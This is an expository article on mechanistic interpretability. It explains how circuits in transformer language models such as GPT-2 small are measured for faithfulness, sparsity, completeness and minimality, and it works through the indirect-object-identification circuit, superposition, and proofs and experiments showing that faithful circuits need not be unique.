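# Faithfulness and Sparsity in Circuit Explanations of Neural Networks

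## What a circuit is, and how faithfulness and sparsity are measured

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that researchers think produces one of the network's behaviours. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks by examining their parts. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and almost every part of the resulting network connects to almost every later part. But if a few dozen parts account for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, a person can hope to study them one at a time.

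Researchers judge a proposed circuit mainly on its faithfulness and sparsity. A circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the whole network after researchers switch off everything outside it, and sparse if it contains few of the network's parts. These aims conflict, since the whole network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing because it isn't sparse.

### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. In each layer a set of attention heads copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons, transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs overwrite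 nothing. They add their outputs to the stream, so that after layer i it holds

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the summed output of that layer's heads and m(i) the output of its MLP. After the last layer the network converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability of coming next.

The residual stream is a sum, so a head in the sixth layer receives the input vector plus the output of every head and MLP in the five layers before it. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge for each of these terms. An edge from u to a later node v means that v operates on the output of u. The nodes of the resulting computational graph are the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and a path is an unbroken chain of edges from input to output.

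The three units differ in how much of the network is affected when one of them is changed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that changing a node's output affects every later part that takes it as input, whereas changing an edge affects only one of those parts directly. Changing a path alters only the influence carried along that chain. The finer units are far more numerous. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Counting the input and output, that makes 158 nodes and 11,611 edges, or 32,491 edges if each head's three inputs are counted separately (the query and key, which determine where the head takes information from, and the value, which determines what it takes). The same graph has about 95 quadrillion paths, because in each layer a path can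 pass through any one head or none, and through the MLP or not.

### Indirect object identification

Our running example is the most studied circuit in a language model, which is in GPT-2 small. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Ranking the right name above the wrong one is easier than producing it outright, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI.

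Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced one head's output, along chosen paths only, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, those paths mattered. They then looked for the heads that fed into the ones they had found, and repeated this step towards the input.

The search found 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name has appeared before. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together produce the same signal by another route. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from John. The three Name Mover Heads there attend mostly to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

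The last two groups fit the story less neatly. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate may hedge against confident mistakes. When they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these to the circuit as Backup Name Mover Heads.

The circuit contains no MLPs, but Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in all their main experiments. In a side test, the model could no longer do the task once they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. The count of 26 heads therefore leaves out the MLPs and everything else the study did not try to remove.

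### Three ways to switch a part off

Researchers test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network. Every node in a transformer still has to output something, so they replace the disabled nodes' outputs with other values. This replacement is called ablation, and researchers disagree about which values to use.

Zero ablation sets a node's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and they objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of the network may depend on the node's usual output level. They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set. Their reference sentences used the same templates with three different random names, so the average kept the information that a name belongs in a given position but not which name it was.

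Counterfactual ablation replaces a node's value with the value it has on another specific input, such as the same sentence with different people in it. Researchers also call this resample ablation or activation patching. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, uses it. The method is attractive because the node only takes values that it produces on some input.

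Yu and colleagues disagree, arguing that a substituted average or counterfactual value still carries traces of the original information and that only zeroing gives a strict test. Part of this dispute is about what the task is. As Miller and colleagues put it, zero ablation suits someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits someone who wants only the choice between names. They also found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to the choice of ablation, so a score means little unless the ablation is reported with it.

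### Faithfulness

The usual formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and *MIB* adopted it:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, normally the logit difference averaged over test inputs. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with everything ablated, which has no information about the particular input. If the full model scores 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the empty circuit's score and the full model's.

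Subtracting the floor can change a circuit's score substantially. With counterfactual ablation, the empty circuit reproduces the model's output on the counterfactual input. If that input has the opposite answer, m(∅) may be as low as −4.0. A circuit with a logit difference of zero, meaning no preference between the two answers, then scores (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a floor. They compared the model's logit difference of 3.56 directly with their circuit's, found a gap of 0.46, and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

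The score can exceed 1. Some parts of a network, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads, work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, which makes it a worse copy of the model. If the circuit in the example above reached 4.7 for this reason, it would score (4.7 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 1.2. When Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit edge by edge, at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified, its median score was well over 100%. The score can also be less than 0, if the circuit falls below the empty circuit.

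### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers correctly if either works. Either circuit alone gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1, but an explanation that includes only one of them is wrong about the model.

The common remedy is to ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and put the result into the same formula. Suppose that in the numerical example the remaining network has a logit difference of 0.85. Its score is (0.85 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.1, so a tenth of the behaviour survives without the circuit. The ideal is 0. In the model with two identical circuits, the remaining network would score 1, which would reveal the omission. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this score completeness,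 even though lower is better. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

Wang and colleagues had asked for more. In their version one removes a set of nodes K from the circuit and the same set from the full model, and the two should still perform alike, whatever K is:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K inside C

where F is the average logit difference. Choosing K to be the entire circuit gives back the leftover test, except for the scaling. Other choices are more revealing, but there are exponentially many of them, so the authors sampled. Random sets, and sets made of a whole group of heads, turned up no large discrepancy. A greedy search, which added nodes to K one at a time so as to widen the gap, reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. On the hardest sets the circuit and the model had almost nothing in common.

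They also built a smaller, naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap to the full model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their proposed circuit. The naive circuit was therefore both smaller and more faithful, but it was much easier to show that it was incomplete, because testing random sets of heads or whole groups of heads was enough.

Their remaining criterion is minimality, which means that the circuit contains no unnecessary nodes. Removing nodes one at a time would make any node with a backup look unnecessary. They therefore tested, for each node, whether it matters once some set of other nodes has been removed. Every node passed, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

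### Sparsity, and why one score is not enough

Sparsity is the share of the graph that the circuit keeps, which depends on what one counts. The IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position, and most heads in the circuit act at only one position in the sentence.

A circuit's measured size also depends on whether nodes or edges are counted. To compare circuits of different kinds, Mueller and colleagues count keeping a node as keeping all of its outgoing edges, and keeping one neuron of a block as keeping the corresponding fraction of that block's edges. Under this rule, keeping a whole node can add many edges to a circuit. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small connects to 145 later components, which accounts for about 1.2% of all edges in the graph. An edge circuit can keep only the two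 or three of those connections that matter.

Faithfulness also changes with circuit size. Most methods give each edge or node an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the output, and keep those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the circuit larger and usually more faithful. Marks and colleagues, for example, produced one circuit small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. A method therefore produces a curve of faithfulness against size, and any single point on that curve mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

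*MIB* summarises the curve in two numbers. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

CPR is high for circuits that promote the right answer, while CMD is low for circuits that match the model, including its mechanisms that suppress the right answer. Suppose faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 20% of the edges, reaches 1.25 at 50%, and falls back to 1 for the full graph, with straight lines between these points. CPR is then 0.10 + 0.34 + 0.56 = 1.00, the same as if the circuit matched the model perfectly at every size, because the later overshoot cancels the early shortfall. CMD adds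 the two deviations, giving 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.20.

In practice, a method can score very differently on the two measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same method on the same task (IOI in Gemma-2, a Google model). No single family of circuits can have both scores, because CPR cannot differ from 1 by more than CMD. The two entries must therefore describe different circuits listed under the same method, some that exaggerate the model's preference more than threefold and others that match it closely.

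Neither area is sensitive to the faithfulness of very small circuits. *MIB* evaluates ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A method that recovered nothing until its circuits reached 1% of the edges, and everything from 2% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.01, which equals the best score that Arad and colleagues list for IOI in any model. Randomly chosen circuits score 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the same score a method would get if every circuit up to half of the graph recovered nothing.

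### Concepts that no single unit stands for

These measures all concern behaviour and leave open how the network encodes the concepts it computes with, such as "this name has already occurred". Arora and colleagues start from the idea, which they trace to Paul Smolensky's 1986 work, that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons. One neuron per concept would be the simplest arrangement, but in a distributed representation the joint activity of many units encodes each concept, and no single unit represents it alone.

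Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish two situations that look alike from the outside. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, "mentions a dog" and "is in French". A dog raises both neurons' activities by 0.7, while French lowers the first by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.7. Each neuron responds to both concepts, so inspecting either one would be confusing. But this is just a code with one neuron per concept, rotated by 45 degrees. The two patterns are still at right angles, so no information is lost, and adding the neurons' activities isolates the dog concept completely.

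Superposition occurs when a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their patterns must overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle that this shortage alone guarantees that some neurons represent more than one concept. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, two concepts stored in one number: a dog adds 1 and French subtracts 1. A probe that treats positive values as "dog" and negative values as "French" is wrong only when both occur together, because they cancel to 0. If each concept appears independently in 5% of texts, this probe recovers about 95% of the variance of each. The best linear probe recovers 50%, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe can therefore fail to find a concept that the network stores.

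Earlier interpretability papers had only speculated that networks do this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it by training very small networks to compress five concepts into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. The literature calls such rarely present concepts sparse, a usage unrelated to the sparsity of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues stressed that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In a real network, researchers also don't know the concepts' directions beforehand, so they have to estimate them, for instance by using a second network to find directions called learned features.

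Superposition and distributed codes make a small circuit harder to interpret. Keeping or removing a unit that carries several concepts keeps or removes all of them, and if the test sentences vary only one concept, the faithfulness score cannot reflect the others. Large units also hide complexity. Each attention head in GPT-2 small writes to 64 dimensions of the residual stream, so 26 heads can hold a code spread across hundreds of directions. A few units may also be enough to shift the logit difference while the rest of the code lies outside the circuit, which is roughly why the naive IOI circuit scored so well on faithfulness.

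A small circuit that reproduces the output may not show how the network represents the concept. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a network's features by the evidence they need. One level is functional substitution, where a replacement leaves the downstream behaviour intact. A high faithfulness score is roughly this kind of evidence, but Shi and colleagues note that a replacement can meet this standard without reproducing the original computation. The most demanding level is mechanistic faithfulness, where the account also predicts the network's internal behaviour and outputs in situations it wasn't fitted to.

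Wang and colleagues did test one demanding prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the name that occurs twice, repeating Mary as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The prediction held, though they conceded that one could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account, based on sentences with only one repeated name, did not cover.

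## Proofs that small faithful circuits need not be unique

A high faithfulness score shows that one circuit can reproduce a behaviour. Other circuits might do so equally well, in which case it would be a mistake to call any one of them "the" mechanism. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that most circuit research assumes each capability of a network has a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism. They call this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis. Networks with two or three units are enough to show that it can fail, but it is harder to establish whether it fails in language models.

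### Two pathways to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple counterexample. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B, so it always equals X. Ablating a unit sets it to 0.

If we keep only A, B becomes 0 and the output is A OR 0, which still equals X. The same holds if we keep only B, and keeping both leaves the network unchanged. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

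Requiring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that includes both pathways, but doesn't settle whether to choose {A} or {B}. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule for choosing between them must rely on something arbitrary, such as the order in which a program lists the units.

Interventions on single units do identify the right circuit. If X is 0 and we force A to be 1, the network outputs 1, but {B} alone would output 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts every result. The completeness score also detects that {A} is incomplete, as it did for the model with two identical circuits, by giving it a 1, the worst possible score.

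Adding interventions can shrink the set of explanations that predict every result correctly, but never enlarge it. We knew which interventions would distinguish the candidates in this example, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding such interventions in a large network as an open problem.

After a small change to the example, the completeness score also fails to detect the omitted unit. Let A, B and C all copy X, and let the output be 1 when at least two of them are 1. The circuit {A, B} is perfectly faithful. Ablating it leaves only C, which can't trigger the output alone, so the completeness score is 0, the best possible. The circuit is also as small as possible, because no single unit is enough. The same is true of {A, C} and {B, C}. To expose the omission, we have to intervene inside the circuit. If X is 1 and we force A to be 0, the network still outputs 1 because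 B and C are both 1, but the circuit {A, B} has only B left and outputs 0.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the same idea in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to explain why circuit-finding methods miss parts of a circuit. They sort a unit's inputs by how they combine. An AND gate responds only if all of its inputs are present, an OR gate responds if any one of them is present, and an ADDER gate sums the separate contributions of its inputs.

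Researchers can test an input in two directions. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one input with a corrupted value, to see whether the output changes. Denoising starts from a run in which everything is corrupted and restores one input. Chen, Yang and colleagues built each gate in a tiny transformer where two attention heads feed one unit. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate, and ablation sets a head to 0. With x as the sum of the two heads, and ReLU(x) equal to x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the unit's output is as follows:

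| Gate | Formula | Both heads on | One head on | Both heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising compares the gate's output with both inputs on to its output with one on. The output changes for AND and ADDER gates but not for OR gates, so noising finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates and none of the inputs to OR gates. Denoising compares the output with both inputs off to the output with one on, and finds all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but none of the inputs to AND gates. Running both tests therefore recovers every input and identifies the type of gate, because AND inputs matter only under noising, OR inputs only under denoising, and ADDER inputs under both.

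Most circuit-finding methods only use noising, and how they handle an OR gate depends on the algorithm. ACDC greedily tries removing edges one at a time and never restores the ones it removes. Once it has removed one input to an OR gate, the other becomes indispensable, so it keeps exactly one of the two, and the search order determines which. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are intact, so it finds neither input.

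This can cause the sorting rule to mislabel edges. If ACDC keeps one OR input under noising and both under denoising, one edge appears in both circuits, so the rule assigns it to an ADDER gate. The two circuits together still contain the whole gate, but the rule labels its edges correctly only for a method like EAP that misses both inputs under noising.

The gates also show that the smallest faithful circuit can differ from the smallest complete circuit, which is the smallest one whose removal destroys the behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input to each OR gate. A network with ten separate two-input OR gates would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest faithful circuits. The smallest complete circuit needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input to each AND gate.

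Chen, Yang and colleagues found a plausible pattern on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Their OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. Their AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, an Induction Head needed both a Duplicate Token Head and a Previous Token Head. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with both tests did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found with noising alone. Faithfulness barely improved except with EAP, which they concede makes it hard to show that their circuits are better.

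Not every unit fits one of the three types. The two-out-of-three unit from the previous example doesn't change its output when it loses one of its three inputs, or when it regains one after losing all three, so both tests would miss all of its inputs.

### The non-uniqueness theorem

OR gates produce several faithful circuits because the network has spare pathways. Chen, Jin and colleagues propose that several faithful circuits can also arise because many different sets of small contributions add up to nearly the same total.

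They start by writing the logits of a circuit C as a sum over its edges:

logits(C) ≈ b + Σ s(e), summed over the edges e in C

where s(e) is what edge e contributes and b is the same for every circuit. Finding two equivalent circuits then means finding two sets of edges with nearly equal sums.

The proof treats each head or MLP as one edge into the residual stream, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits that contain exactly half of them. It then divides the range of possible sums into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, the sums of at least two circuits must fall into the same cell and so differ by at most δ on every logit.

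Finally, they use the model's margin, which is the gap between its highest logit and the next highest. Suppose this margin is at least γ on every input. If a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the gap between any two logits changes by less than γ, so the top answer stays the same. The circuit therefore has exactly the same accuracy as the model.

The count alone isn't enough for the margin argument. Two circuits in the same cell are close to each other, but both may be far from the full model, so Chen, Jin and colleagues separately assume that the circuits stay close to it. In the theorem itself, they also assume that two matching sets of edges with low overlap exist, where overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit.

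A supporting lemma derives the low-overlap pair by counting, but only if the average cell contains more circuits than the number that overlap too much with any given circuit. For circuits of 15 edges out of 156, an overlap limit of 5% allows one shared edge. About 44% of all circuits of this size share two or more edges with any given one, so the condition holds only if there are at most two cells. Real tests need far more cells, because the number of cells multiplies with every prompt. The theorem is best read as a conditional claim that if two quite different sets of edges make nearly the same contribution, and both stay close to the full model, then both are as accurate as the model.

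The sum also assumes that each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are present, which makes every unit an ADDER gate. AND gates, OR gates and two-out-of-three units all violate this assumption. Chen, Jin and colleagues justify it as a local approximation around the full model, but it is unclear whether the approximation still holds once 97% of the edges have been removed. They also leave out the transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, making each contribution depend on the others.

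### A behaviour spread over 100 units

The margin argument works because accuracy depends only on the sign of the logit difference, not its size. Suppose 100 units each add 0.05 to the logit difference on every input, for a total of 5.0, and the logit difference is 0 without them. A circuit made of any ten of these units has a logit difference of 0.5. This is positive on every input, so the circuit has perfect accuracy, but its normalised faithfulness is only 0.5 / 5.0 = 0.1.

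The theorem's margin condition allows even this. With a margin of 5.0, each logit may move by just under 2.5. The ten-unit circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.5, possibly by lowering the right answer's logit by 2.25 and raising the wrong one's by 2.25.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten units out of 100, and all of them are equally accurate. We could even divide the 100 units into ten circuits that share no units. If we instead require a faithfulness of 0.9, a circuit needs 90 units. Any two such circuits share at least 80 units, so they differ much less, but they are no longer sparse.

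Suppose the 100 units together encode a concept such as "this name has already occurred". A single unit achieves perfect accuracy as a circuit, although it carries only 1% of the signal. The ten-unit circuit's faithfulness of 0.1 shows that most of the signal is elsewhere. Ablating this circuit leaves a logit difference of 4.5, so its completeness is 0.9, and accuracy stays perfect. Attribution scores don't help to choose a circuit, because all 100 units have the same score. A greedy search that discards any unit whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than 0.1 would discard them all.

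### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues searched directly for low-overlap circuits. They used DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues that learns an on/off switch for every edge, and set all edges outside the circuit to zero. They call a circuit that works under this condition a sheaf. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They used the detailed graph of GPT-2 small, which has about 32,500 edges, rather than the simplified 156-edge graph from the proof.

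On IOI, one circuit had 1,158 edges and another had 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance, though two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Across nine sets of test sentences, including grammatical agreement and code documentation, the paired circuits had accuracies between 91% and 100% and overlaps between 4.1% and 11%. They shared many more nodes than edges, so much of the difference is in how the nodes connect.

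These results are good evidence that accuracy doesn't single out one set of edges, but weaker evidence that the model runs several separate mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. If A and B were the two pathways of an OR gate, B would have kept working. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or some of the 30,000 edges outside both, which were off when B ran alone, interfere with B.

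There are also signs that the circuits share a core. When Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the IOI search 20 times, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. If each search had picked its 3% of the edges at random, we would expect no edge to appear in all 20. An 11-edge core that they built by intersecting circuits had an accuracy of over 90% by itself. They take the small overlap between the 20 circuits as evidence against a shared mechanism, but this overlap can only shrink as more circuits are added.

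From this core they extracted a chain of three edges, from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output. Its accuracy is 86.7%. Head 10.7 is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. The chain feeds only the head's value input, not its queries or keys, so the head presumably attends equally to all the earlier words. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If this is right, the chain is accurate because of a shortcut that the head does not use in the intact model.

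Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The edges behave like a unit that needs any two of its three parts, which testing one edge at a time would miss. When they barred DiscoGP from using all three edges, it found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

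It did find accurate circuits without them when the authors split IOI into its two word orders and searched each separately. That split makes the task much easier, because the answer is always the first name in sentences ordered like the Mary and John example and always the second name in the other order. A circuit for a single order can rely on position without detecting the repeated name, so this result doesn't show that the full IOI task can be done without the core.

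How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the search rewarded correct answers. When it rewarded matching the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. This is consistent with the OR-gate example, where a more demanding test left fewer candidates, though circuits with 34% overlap still differ substantially.

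Chen, Jin and colleagues explain their findings with the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. The theorem describes what would follow if a model contained two matching sets of edges with little overlap. The hypothesis adds that language models do contain such sets for a given task, which the researchers take as a sign that behaviour emerges from a dense mixture of competing and partly redundant mechanisms. Their experiments support the existence of such circuits in GPT-2 small when judged by accuracy. However, they don't establish that the model uses a dense mixture, because a search that can switch 32,500 edges on or off might assemble a route that the intact model never uses. One way to check would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, the kind of control that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

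### Four kinds of minimality

Researchers often ask for a minimal circuit in the hope of avoiding these ambiguities, but "minimal" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four, using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. The network's output is the exclusive or (XOR) of the units, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The units are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

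| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of units breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | {v₁} |

The locally minimal circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} shows why it isn't enough to test one unit at a time. Removing only v₂ makes the circuit fail because nothing cancels v₃, but removing both v₂ and v₃ restores the right output. Even subset-minimal circuits need not be unique, since {v₁}, {v₂, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} are all subset-minimal and have no units in common.

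Stronger guarantees generally require more faithfulness checks. For a graph with n elements, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in roughly log n checks. Repeatedly trying to remove each remaining element finds a locally minimal circuit in at most about n² checks. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the first method takes about 15 checks and the second takes up to about a billion.

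A single greedy pass of n checks finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding elements to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness isn't monotonic. In the XOR network, adding v₂ to the faithful circuit {v₁} makes it unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter definition of faithfulness. A circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the model's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. This must hold for every combination of values that the units outside the circuit can take as the input varies over a second region. Faithfulness is then monotonic if the second region contains the first and the combinations include all those in which different units take their values from different inputs.

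Blocking sets can be used to find a cardinally minimal circuit. A blocking set is a group of elements of which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. Under monotonic faithfulness, a smallest set that includes at least one element from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Checking only small blocking sets gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. Checking larger ones eventually gives the exact answer, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially.

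Hadad and colleagues tested these methods on small image classifiers, using software that proves bounds on a network's output. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an ordinary greedy search that tested sampled inputs took 0.23 seconds and kept about 16 filters (the units of an image network). Only 46.5% of its circuits stayed close to the model throughout the surrounding region of inputs. The search with proofs took about 50 minutes and kept 19 filters on average, and all of its circuits stayed close to the model throughout that region. They acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

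Their stricter definition leaves only one circuit, {A, B}, in the OR-gate example. When X is 0, setting B to 1, its value on the other input, makes the circuit {A} output 1 instead of 0, so {A} fails. The circuit {B} fails in the same way. With the two-out-of-three unit, however, {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} each give the right output whatever the value of the unit left out. All three are provably faithful and as small as possible.

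## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which of several equally faithful circuits is the right one, so we cannot measure how often a highly faithful circuit is wrong. Researchers therefore study networks small enough for a computer to test every possible circuit, and networks built to run a particular program. In these networks, they can ask whether the most faithful small circuit is also the right one.

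### Every subcircuit of a logic-gate network

A series of posts on the forum LessWrong, of which *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is the fourth, studies networks trained to compute logic gates such as XOR. Each network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two to four neurons. A subcircuit is a subset of a network's neurons and of the connections between them. With two neurons per hidden layer and one output, a network has 10 connections and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of connections. With three neurons per hidden layer there are 262,144 sets, and with four about 268 million, so a complete search is practical only for very small networks.

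In a network trained on XOR, several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs. Many were not contained in one another, so they weren't just larger and smaller versions of one circuit. Some had the same number of connections in different arrangements, so counting connections couldn't always distinguish them.

The experimenters also tested more inputs, adding noise and then multiplying the inputs by a large factor, so that (0, 1) became (0, 10). These tests still did not clearly separate the two leading candidates. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one candidate was more robust to noise while another extrapolated better, so the choice between them depends on which test one cares about.

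Intervening on neurons gave a little more information. When the experimenters set neurons inside the circuit to values they normally take, one of the two candidates predicted the full network's response slightly better. Setting them to extreme values made almost every candidate look good, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high inputs. Extreme changes to neurons outside the circuit made every candidate look bad, because they changed the full network's output and the circuit doesn't include those neurons. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports that counterfactual tests, which compare what happened with what would have happened in another situation, separated the candidates better than observation or intervention alone, but that this result depends on the causal framework used to define those situations.

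The network in this study is known to compute XOR, but its mechanism isn't known. Its weights were learned in training, so nobody can say in advance which neurons should be in the circuit. The study shows that even in a complete list of candidates, none may be clearly best, but it can't show that the correct one was identified by a test.

There is a further ambiguity once the circuit is fixed, because one circuit can fit several algorithms. Take a network for XOR with two hidden neurons:

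h₁ = ReLU(x + y),  h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1),  output = h₁ − 2h₂

If we call a neuron "on" when its value is above 0, then h₁ computes x OR y and h₂ computes x AND y. The output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. We could describe this step as "h₁ and not h₂" or as "exactly one of h₁ and h₂". Both are right on all four inputs, because h₂ is never on while h₁ is off. To tell them apart, we have to force h₁ to 0 while h₂ is 1. The output is then −2, which counts as off and agrees only with "h₁ and not h₂". The choice of algorithm therefore depends on behaviour that no input produces.

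### Networks built to run a program

A stricter test needs a network whose mechanism is known because someone built it in. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how InterpBench, a collection of such networks, was made. A person first writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr then turns the program into transformer weights. These weights look quite unlike trained ones, so a new transformer is then trained to carry out the same computation in the same circuit, with weights closer to those from ordinary training.

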